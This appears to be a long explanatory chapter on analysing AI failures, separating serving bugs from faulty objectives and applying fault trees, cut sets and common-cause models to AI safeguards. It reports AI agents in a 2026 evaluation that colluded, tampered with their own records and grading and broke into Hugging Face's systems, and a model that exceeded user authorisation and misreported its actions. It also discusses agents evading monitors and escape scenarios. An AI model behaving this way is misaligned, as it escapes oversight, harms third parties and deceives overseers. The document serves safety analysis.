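Odd words can also appear for reasons unrelated to training. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users replies that turned into nonsense. In its incident report, OpenAI attributed this to an update to the software that runs the model. A language model handles words as numbers, and on some configurations of graphics chips the software chose slightly wrong numbers, which produced strings of words that made no sense.

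Anthropic described a less obvious case in its September 2025 post-mortem on Claude, its language model. Three infrastructure bugs had made some answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests to servers set up for a different length of text. Another occasionally gave a high probability to words that should hardly ever appear, so a reply to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third, a compiler fault, sometimes made the software choose the next word from the wrong candidates. The bugs overlapped and affected different machines at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed much of the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake.

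These failures fit the definition of degraded output. The stray Thai characters served no goal, and they depended on which machine handled the request. Both companies fixed their problems by correcting the software, without changing a reward. Mentions of goblins, by contrast, were grammatical and concentrated where the reward had encouraged them. Running the same parameters on other machines would help distinguish a serving fault from a learned habit.

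The two cases give an engineer good reason to rule out faults outside the objective before looking for a wrong goal. But degraded output can also come from the objective itself, as when Ziegler and colleagues' reward for positive reviews led to gibberish.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each give an agent a program and one specific vulnerability to exploit. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately inside a closed environment, but many of them exchanged messages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

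OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

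Many of the agents had tasks that they probably could not solve. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This suggests that the agents misbehaved partly because they were not succeeding at their tasks, as did the compiler agent in SWE-Marathon that faked its outputs.

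Their behaviour showed the usual signs of purpose. According to METR, the agents were seeking a passing score on tasks they could not complete. Some tried to substitute easier target programs, some to alter the records of their own actions, and others to interfere with the grading. When an opportunity to attack Hugging Face appeared, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. One coordinating agent had treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible link to the target programs, and it seemed to stop pursuing this after others searched and found no connection. A system acting for a result would be expected to give up a method that no longer helps, but METR notes that this agent's record ended soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of its computing budget.

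The agents also wasted effort by duplicating each other's work and getting into conflicts, and they sometimes crashed their own machines during experiments. METR found no sign that by 13 July they had achieved their main aim of reliably fooling the scorer. An agent's messages could show that it had crashed its machine in a risky experiment it volunteered to run for the others, though a record of the crash alone might look like degraded output.

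### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the incident reward hacking and says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the target program. If their only goal had been to get answers, they could have stopped there. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how to pass this check from other runs' files on Hugging Face.

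OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The attack could not have raised any agent's score, and it looks pointless unless one knows about the agents' mistaken assumption. A system can therefore pursue a goal persistently and still do things that don't help it, when it is mistaken about its situation. An investigator who judges purpose only by whether the actions worked will miss the goal in such cases.

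Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI found that agents were asking for public material about the evaluation tasks as early as 8 July, and the same files could contain both solutions and clues about scoring. There is also no reason to expect that all 700 agents had the same motive.

It is less clear whose score the agents were trying to raise. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks but give the others useful information, which seems odd if each agent wanted only its own reward. However, the agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with less to lose, either because they had little budget left or because they had already seen a flag and so expected the scorer to reject them. METR also found a general inclination to help other agents, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some of the agents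 may have treated these requests as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this taught them to cooperate where they were not supposed to.

### What training had rewarded

The incident counts as a fault in the objective only if something was wrong with the reward or with what the models had learned from it. OpenAI searched its training records and found that training had often rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden copy. It found a way to read the hidden copy, submitted that instead, and received a positive reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of these runs, agents also became more likely to probe their surroundings when their normal tools failed. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become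 more common overall, but more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

This makes a faulty training reward a likely cause. Anthropic's experiment with Hacker-Opus makes it more plausible, because the researchers compared a model before and after training on tasks it could cheat on. OpenAI has not published a similar comparison for its research model. OpenAI also points out that users often want shortcuts, which makes it hard to write a reward that punishes only the bad ones.

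OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. More time gives an agent more chances to find a dishonest route. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent in longer runs. The two findings are compatible because agents can reach the same end in different ways.

Instructions also had a large effect. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower. The incident is therefore good evidence of what these models could do under the test conditions, but a poor guide to how often customers would see similar behaviour.

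### A model that overstepped its instructions

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor.

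The same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This fits the theory of better planning towards a wrong target, which predicts fewer failures from giving up and more from going too far. But the press accounts give no failure rates, and OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the reward was at fault.

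### How much incident reports can establish

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens, because companies and journalists report the striking ones. Suppose a company's models fail aimlessly 1,000 times in a year and purposefully 20 times. If 1 per cent of the aimless failures and half of the purposeful ones become public, readers will see ten of each. The bias can also hide faults in a model's objective. OpenAI investigated the goblins because users and employees noticed them, but a reward that made answers slightly vaguer might never have attracted attention.

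The developer usually has to reconstruct the cause, and it controls most of the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it examined date from 7 July or later. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI's explanation of the training faults rests only on OpenAI's own evidence.

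A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for these restrictions and argued that outside investigators should have the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. METR, however, was grateful for the early access and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Both views are reasonable, because METR learned a lot about the agents' behaviour but could not determine its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a fuller inquiry would need to establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. That could take weeks or months, but METR's team had six days at OpenAI.

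The team had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. It could not rule out that they had lied. About 7 per cent of the records were also unreliable because agents had altered parts of them, though all the alterations that METR found were small tests.

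Others can also misreport the findings when they use them. Ozer and colleagues, who based a simulation on the incident, give 7 per cent as the success rate among agents that tried to falsify their records, but METR's figure was the share of all the records it examined.

Finally, an agent's stated reasons may not be the causes of its actions. Training may have shaped a language model's written reasoning to sound sensible. That reasoning is more convincing when it predicts what the agent will do. In the Hugging Face case, agents that had already seen a flag wrote that the scorer would reject them, and they looked for ways to erase the evidence. Agents that had not seen one sometimes received warnings to avoid it. These differences in behaviour support the view that the agents acted on what they expected the scorer to do.

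Researchers could test METR's explanation of the motive more directly by giving new agents the same impossible tasks and telling half of them, truthfully, that nobody will check how they got the flag. If METR is right, those agents should submit the flag and stop, while the others keep looking for a way to fool the scorer. METR could not run this experiment on the research model that drove the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

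## How a fault tree is built for a system with a learned objective

There have been few serious AI accidents, and the public reports are a biased sample, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Engineers who design reactors and spacecraft also have few accidents to count, so they break an accident down into simpler events that they can study separately. One of their main tools is the *fault tree*, a diagram of how those events combine to cause the accident.

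Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000), a set of course notes, traces the method to H. Watson of Bell Labs and A. Mearns, who developed it around 1961 to evaluate the launch controls of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. Early in NASA's Apollo project, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, as Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues explain in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

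### Working back from an unwanted event

The unwanted event goes at the top of the tree, so analysts call it the *top event*. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues warn in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) that the analysis becomes unmanageable if the top event is too general and gives too narrow a view of the system if it is too specific. For an AI agent, "the agent causes harm" would probably be too general and "the agent deletes the March invoices" too specific.

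The analyst asks what could directly bring about the top event, then what could bring about each of those causes, and so on. A *gate* joins each event to the ones below it:

- With an *OR gate*, the upper event occurs if at least one of the lower events does.
- With an *AND gate*, the upper event occurs only if all the lower events do.

Vesely and colleagues illustrate the OR gate with a closed valve. The valve may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test. Each event below the gate is the same closed valve with a more specific cause. Their example of an AND gate is a site that loses all its own DC power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail.

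The branches end in *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further. If the aim is to calculate a probability, Vesely and colleagues recommend stopping at components for which failure data are available. They also stress that a tree includes only the faults the analyst finds credible, not everything that could go wrong.

An *event tree* runs in the opposite direction, from an initial event such as a burst pipe, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to the possible outcomes. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, analysts take a system's parts one at a time and list how each could fail and what would follow, without considering combinations of failures.

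A fault tree can include events in which every part works. Vesely and colleagues describe a bridge that opens for ships when its attendant gives the command. If the attendant gives the command at the wrong moment, the bridge still opens as designed. They call this a *fault* and reserve *failure* for a part that does not work. Ericson calls it a *command fault*.

An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal fits this category rather well. Its network, tools and servers may all work, yet it issues a command nobody wanted. An analyst who wrote "the model fails" in the tree might look only for a malfunction. Ericson advises against the word "fail" because it gives too little information, and Vesely and colleagues want each event to specify what is wrong and when. The analyst could follow both pieces of advice by writing "the agent requests another customer's password during a routine backup".

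### Cut sets and probabilities

A *cut set* is a combination of basic events that together suffice for the top event. It is *minimal* if leaving out any one of its events would make it insufficient. Suppose the top event requires both "A or B" and "A or C". If A occurs, it meets both requirements by itself. Otherwise, B and C must both occur. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A} and {B, C}. In Boolean algebra, where addition stands for OR and multiplication for AND,

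(A + B)(A + C) = A + BC.

Two rules give the probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has occurred. If the two events are independent, it equals P(B). Analysts usually calculate the probability of each minimal cut set and add the results. This counts any overlap between cut sets more than once, so it slightly overestimates the total when the probabilities are small.

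Finding the cut sets before calculating is important because the same event can appear in several branches. In Ericson's version of this example, A, B and C each have a probability of two in a million. Working up the tree gate by gate gives each of the two branches a probability of four in a million, and multiplying these gives 16 in a trillion. The correct answer is about two in a million, 125,000 times higher, because A alone is enough to cause the top event.

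### A small tree for a deployed agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent to manage its servers. The top event is that, during its first year, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody authorised. For this to happen, the agent's objective must have a fault serious enough to make it attempt such an action, testing must miss the fault, and a runtime safeguard, such as a program that blocks suspicious commands, must fail to stop the attempt. All the numbers in this tree are invented.

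```
Harmful unauthorised action (0.0005)
└─ AND
   ├─ Objective fault (0.05)
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Reward measures the wrong thing (0.03)
   │     ├─ Error in the reward code (0.005)
   │     └─ Wrong goal learned from a correct reward (0.015)
   ├─ Testing misses the fault (0.1)
   └─ Runtime safeguard fails (0.1)
```

If the three main events are independent, the probability of the top event is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The 0.05 is the sum of the probabilities of the three ways a fault can enter the objective. If these are also independent, the exact figure is 0.0493, so the sum is a close approximation.

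The tree has three minimal cut sets, each made up of one kind of objective fault, a missed test and a failed safeguard. The probability of the cut set is 0.0003 when the fault is a reward that measures the wrong thing, 0.00005 when it is a coding error and 0.00015 when it is goal misgeneralisation.

Stamatelatos and colleagues describe several ways to measure how much an event matters. One is its contribution to the total probability, which is 60 per cent for a reward that measures the wrong thing. Another is how far the total would fall if the event never happened. Eliminating coding errors would lower it only from 0.0005 to 0.00045. A third is how far the total would rise if the event were certain. It would rise tenfold, to 0.005, if testing always missed the fault, and twentyfold, to 0.01, if the agent certainly had an objective fault.

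When event A affects event B, Vesely and colleagues require the analyst to define the second event as "B given the occurrence of A". The 0.1 must therefore be the chance that the safeguard fails when the agent has an objective fault that testing missed. This may be quite different from how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use.

The tree also leaves out harmful actions unrelated to the objective. A bug in the serving software might scramble the agent's output into a destructive command. If the bug arrives in an update after testing, only the runtime safeguard can stop the command. If this failure has a probability of 0.001, an OR gate at the top would add a cut set with a probability of 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, bringing the total to 0.0006. Degraded output of this kind is 50 times less likely than an objective fault in this example, but it contributes a sixth of the risk because one fewer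 safeguard has to fail.

### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a much larger tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They considered an AI that repeatedly improves itself, or builds better successors, until it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it could achieve complete world domination.

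A catastrophe requires the superintelligence to gain this advantage and to act unsafely. Each of these main branches requires three conditions.

| The superintelligence gains a decisive advantage | Its actions are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People build the initial self-improving AI | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
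| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely |

The branch closest to an objective fault is the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Barrett and Baum divide these attempts into mathematical proof before launch, human guidance while the AI improves itself, and anything else. Each may fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, someone makes a mistake in carrying it out, or an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure can happen before or during self-improvement, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 basic events.

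A wrong theory roughly corresponds to a reward that measures the wrong thing, and a mistake in carrying out the theory roughly corresponds to an error in the reward's code. Goal misgeneralisation has no branch of its own, but an analyst could place it under a wrong theory or one of the catch-all events.

Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities, because they considered many of the quantities highly uncertain and thought rigorous estimates would take much more research. In their model, each event either happens or does not. They also left open what counts as a major catastrophe or a safe AI, except that they did not treat humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe in itself.

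They were unsure which gate to use at two points and labelled both "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction and anything else. It should be an AND gate if any one measure is enough to keep the AI safe, because all four must then fail, and an OR gate if the AI needs all four, because a single failure is then enough. Suppose that each measure fails independently with a probability of 0.2, another invented number. The AND gate gives 0.0016 and the OR gate gives 0.59, about 370 times as much. Better estimates of the four probabilities would be little use until somebody settled which gate was right.

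The account of containment is similarly ambiguous, apparently by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. They then restate this as though both had to fail. Since they define containment as any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, an AND gate seems to fit better.

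### A simulation of five stages

In September 2026, Ozer and colleagues quantified a simpler structure based on the Hugging Face incident. They assumed that an AI agent harms an outside organisation only if it takes a prohibited shortcut to raise its score, escapes containment, obtains usable access, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection. In a fault tree, these five events would form a single cut set.

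They calculated each stage's probability, *p*, from the agent's capability, the weakness of particular controls and other inputs, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation for escaping containment, for example, is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness.

When controls are weak, the average inputs are a capability of 0.625 and an isolation weakness of 0.714. These make the right-hand side about 0.11, which corresponds to a 53 per cent chance of escape. With stronger isolation, the average weakness is 0.2 and the chance falls to 35 per cent.

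For each of 100,000 runs, the program drew the inputs from assumed distributions, calculated the five probabilities and drew at random whether each stage occurred. The researchers repeated this for four combinations of controls. An incident occurred in 2.498 per cent of runs when isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation were all weak. Strong isolation alone lowered this to 1.868 per cent, and strong monitoring alone lowered it to 1.093 per cent. With all four controls strong, the figure was 0.301 per cent.

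Putting the average inputs into the equations shows where the reduction comes from.

| Stage | Weak controls (%) | Strong controls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited shortcut | 36 | 36 |
| Escape from containment | 53 | 35 |
| Usable access | 46 | 25 |
| Persistence | 32 | 21 |
| Failure of detection | 75 | 33 |
| All five | 2.1 | 0.23 |

The whole sequence becomes about nine times less likely, although no single stage becomes as much as two and a half times less likely. The totals are a little lower than in the simulation, where an unusually capable agent is more likely to get through several stages in the same run.

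The chance of a prohibited shortcut is the same in both columns because none of the four controls affects it. That chance depends on the agent's capability, the pressure to score well and the difficulty of the task, and the equation has no input for how developers trained the agent. Analysts can therefore use the model to compare ways of containing an agent, but not to estimate the benefit of correcting a faulty reward.

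Ozer and colleagues warn that all the inputs are assumptions, which they did not fit to data from OpenAI, Hugging Face or other deployed systems. They want readers to interpret the percentages only within the model. The error range they give for weak controls, 2.401 to 2.595 per cent, reflects only random variation between simulated runs.

To test how much the result depended on their choices, they varied every coefficient by up to 25 per cent and repeated the comparison 300 times. Strong controls throughout always produced the fewest incidents, between 73.9 and 98.3 per cent fewer than weak controls throughout, which always produced the most. This consistent order is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing a coefficient by a quarter cannot reverse its sign. Stronger controls therefore always reduce risk in this model, and only random variation could have changed which combination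 came out safest. The advantage of monitoring over isolation also comes partly from the model's design, since monitoring enters the equations for two stages and isolation for only one.

The researchers also compared their 2.498 per cent with the rate of reward tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment, and concluded that their range was not obviously incompatible with it. But the simulated rate is 18 times as high, and Denison's model did not have to break out of anything or steal credentials, so the comparison is a weak check.

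### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* combines event trees and fault trees to estimate the chances of many accidents in a whole plant or vehicle. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an assessment of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of these methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

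Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how methods such as fault trees might work for advanced AI. They think the traditional form fits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can largely identify in advance how a system might fail. Language models work in open-ended settings, the logic behind their decisions is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. The question is somewhat urgent because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

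One adaptation is PRA for AI, a framework Wisakanto and colleagues published in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors start with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, the actions open to it and the areas of life it could affect, rather than with a list of familiar accidents or attacks. They consider hazards that come from competence as well as from incompetence, a useful distinction for a system whose goal may be wrong. They then trace paths forwards from the system's features to possible harms and, as in a fault tree, backwards from the harms to the features.

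The framework produces risk bands instead of single probabilities, along with a record of the assumptions and uncertainties. This avoids false precision, though an assessor can still choose the wrong band. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but their assessment is not independent because Wisakanto is one of them.

*Bayesian networks* are diagrams that give the probability of each event for every combination of the events that influence it. They can represent dependence between events directly, and analysts can update them as evidence arrives. However, they need many estimates that experts find hard to make. An event with three yes-or-no influences requires eight conditional probabilities. An AND gate with three inputs requires none, because it sets the probability to one if all three occur and to zero otherwise.

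*The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025) proposed "Mechanistic Failure Trees" for reward hacking, which work differently from fault trees despite the similar name, and tested its wider approach on a small language-model system. Its method gives each decision a risk score, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. With every weight set to one, the three main numbers in the deployed agent's tree add up to 0.25, and a perfect runtime safeguard would lower this only to 0.15. In the fault tree, a perfect safeguard lowers the probability to zero. Adding scores may help show where risk is concentrated, but it does not identify which combinations of events are enough to cause harm.

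### Using a tree without reliable probabilities

Barrett and Baum argued that even an unquantified tree can help people discuss a risk, decide which early signs to monitor and find places to intervene. An analyst can do much of this from the cut sets alone. If a cut set contains only one event, that event could cause the accident by itself. If it consists of failures of similar safeguards, one cause might defeat them all.

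No single event in the deployed agent's tree is enough to cause an accident. Once the tree includes the serving bug, though, it shows that testing before deployment protects against only some accidents, while failure of the runtime safeguard appears in every cut set. An engineer can learn this without knowing any of the probabilities, and might respond by testing the agent again after each software update.

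Stamatelatos and colleagues also recommend converting a fault tree into a *success tree*, which shows what would prevent the top event. For the deployed agent, a runtime safeguard that never failed would be enough to prevent the accident. Otherwise, the company would have to prevent the serving bug and either catch every objective fault in testing or prevent all three kinds. Nobody can fully guarantee any of these, but the list helps an engineer check whether a proposed measure covers every route to the accident.

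Some comparisons are also more reliable than the numbers behind them. If the events are independent, halving the chance that the runtime safeguard fails halves the total risk, whatever the other probabilities are. Halving the chance that testing misses an objective fault reduces the total risk by less, about 42 per cent with the invented numbers, because it doesn't reduce the risk from the serving bug.

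The absolute figures are much less reliable. Ericson treats the results of all fault trees as estimates for relative comparison. He thinks the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten million matters, but the difference between 1.1 and 8.7 in a million matters less. The uncertainty for AI could easily be greater. If each of the three main numbers in the agent's original tree could be three times too high or too low, the probability of the top event could range from about one in 54,000 to one in 74.

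The tree at least shows what a company would have to measure to narrow that range. To estimate how often testing misses an objective fault, the company could train some models with known faults and count how many of them its testers find without being told about the faults. Given how hard Hacker-Opus was to detect, one miss in ten may be too low an estimate for a model that has learned to seek reward.

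## The assumptions that fault trees make, and when they fail

The deployed agent's fault tree puts the chance of a harmful unauthorised action at one in 2,000. Bad inputs could make that figure wrong, but so could the way an analyst combines them. The usual calculation relies on six assumptions:

- *Independence*: the basic events are independent, or the analyst knows how they depend on each other.
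- *Fixed rates*: the chance of each failure does not change in response to the safeguards.
- *Monotone structure*: improving a part never makes the whole less safe.
- *Two states*: each event either happens or doesn't.
- *Completeness*: the tree includes every important cause.
- *A trigger*: some identifiable event starts the accident.

Degraded output is compatible with most of these, at least roughly. Purposeful behaviour can violate all six.

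### Failures with a common cause

The one-in-2,000 figure comes from multiplying a 0.05 chance of an objective fault by a 0.1 chance that testing misses it and a 0.1 chance that the runtime safeguard fails. Engineers speak of a *common-cause failure* when several safeguards fail together for one reason. A simple way to allow for this, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures affects all the safeguards at once. If two checks each fail with probability *p*, then

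P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If the two checks share 20 per cent of their failures, the probability that both fail is 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264. The probability of the top event then rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0013, or one in 760. If they share all their failures, it rises to 0.005, and the second check adds no protection.

The effect is much larger with more safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. If 20 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, the beta-factor model gives 0.02, 200 million times the independent figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the shared cause, so adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would make no noticeable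 difference.

When output is degraded, engineers can often find and remove the common cause. If a monitoring program runs on the same serving software as the agent, one bad update could scramble both the agent's commands and the monitor's verdicts. Running them on separate software would prevent this. When behaviour is purposeful, the common cause may be the agent itself. An agent that can tell when people are watching might behave well in testing and later avoid the monitor, whatever software the monitor uses. Hacker-Opus was hard to detect with normal evaluations and tried to evade monitoring.

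### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from one specification, and the versions vote on each output. Software engineers have long hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote for a simple anti-missile system. Every program was right on more than 99 per cent of a million random tests, but at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of them. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases.

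The shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to the same error. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original study, they had examined one small problem and concluded that N-version systems might be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that nobody should use them.

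Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Among the 48 programs that passed an initial check, two or more failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

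Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It removed mistakes that only one program made, including nearly all the 10,469 failures of the worst one, but some groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 problems. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that gain.

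Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If a company replaces its checking model with a more accurate one, the new model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger fraction of them may match the agent's.

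Models' errors are also correlated outside standard tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct models were often outnumbered.

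This matters when a company uses one language model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer. A checker that differs from the model it checks should help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how alike 38 models' writing was by compressing samples from two models together. They scored how often each pair made the same errors on other tasks, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum possible agreement. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

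These studies all concern unintentional mistakes on tasks with known answers. They are good evidence that a checking model may share an agent's systematic errors, but none tested a checker against an agent with a wrong goal. Random errors are easier to handle. If an agent garbles one command in a hundred at random, a second attempt will usually be fine.

Testing may never show whether two safeguards are independent when failures are very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion about separately written programs at NASA. A tester would need about three million attempts without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million attempts.

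### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai examined seven ways of making an AI system safe and asked which could fail under each of seven conditions. Four are training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, learning from a weaker supervisor, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then alters them. *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

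| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| The model generalises from alignment training in a dangerous way | 6 |
| The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | 4 or 5 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 or 5 |
| Something in training causes emergent misalignment | 4 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3 to 5 |
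| Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety | 2 or 3 |

The ranges reflect cases that Dung and Mai left open and a few where their table and text disagree. The three methods that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weaker supervision) share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, though both could fail if alignment training generalises badly.

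Two techniques that share a weakness can fail together more often than independent techniques would, but less often than perfectly correlated ones. Suppose a condition has a 20 per cent chance of arising. When it arises, each technique fails half the time, independently of the other, and neither fails otherwise. Each technique then has a failure probability of 0.1, and both fail with probability 0.05. The probability that both fail would be 0.01 if their failures were fully independent and 0.1 if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it does not cover testing or monitoring, the two checks in the deployed agent's tree.

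### Failure rates that respond to safeguards

Fixed failure rates are a reasonable assumption for most degraded output, provided the analyst revises them after each software update, because the underlying faults do not adapt to safeguards. A better alarm does not make a worn valve fail more often, and a bug in serving software does not change to get round a filter. The assumption can fail for an agent with a goal, which may change its methods when a safeguard blocks one of them.

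For example, an agent might be able to take customer data by email or through a backup system. The company's monitor misses 30 per cent of attempts by email and 20 per cent of attempts through backups, so the agent uses email. The company then improves email monitoring until it misses only 1 per cent. An analyst who assumes that the agent will keep using email concludes that its chance of success has fallen by a factor of 30. But if the agent switches to backups, its chance of success falls only to 20 per cent.

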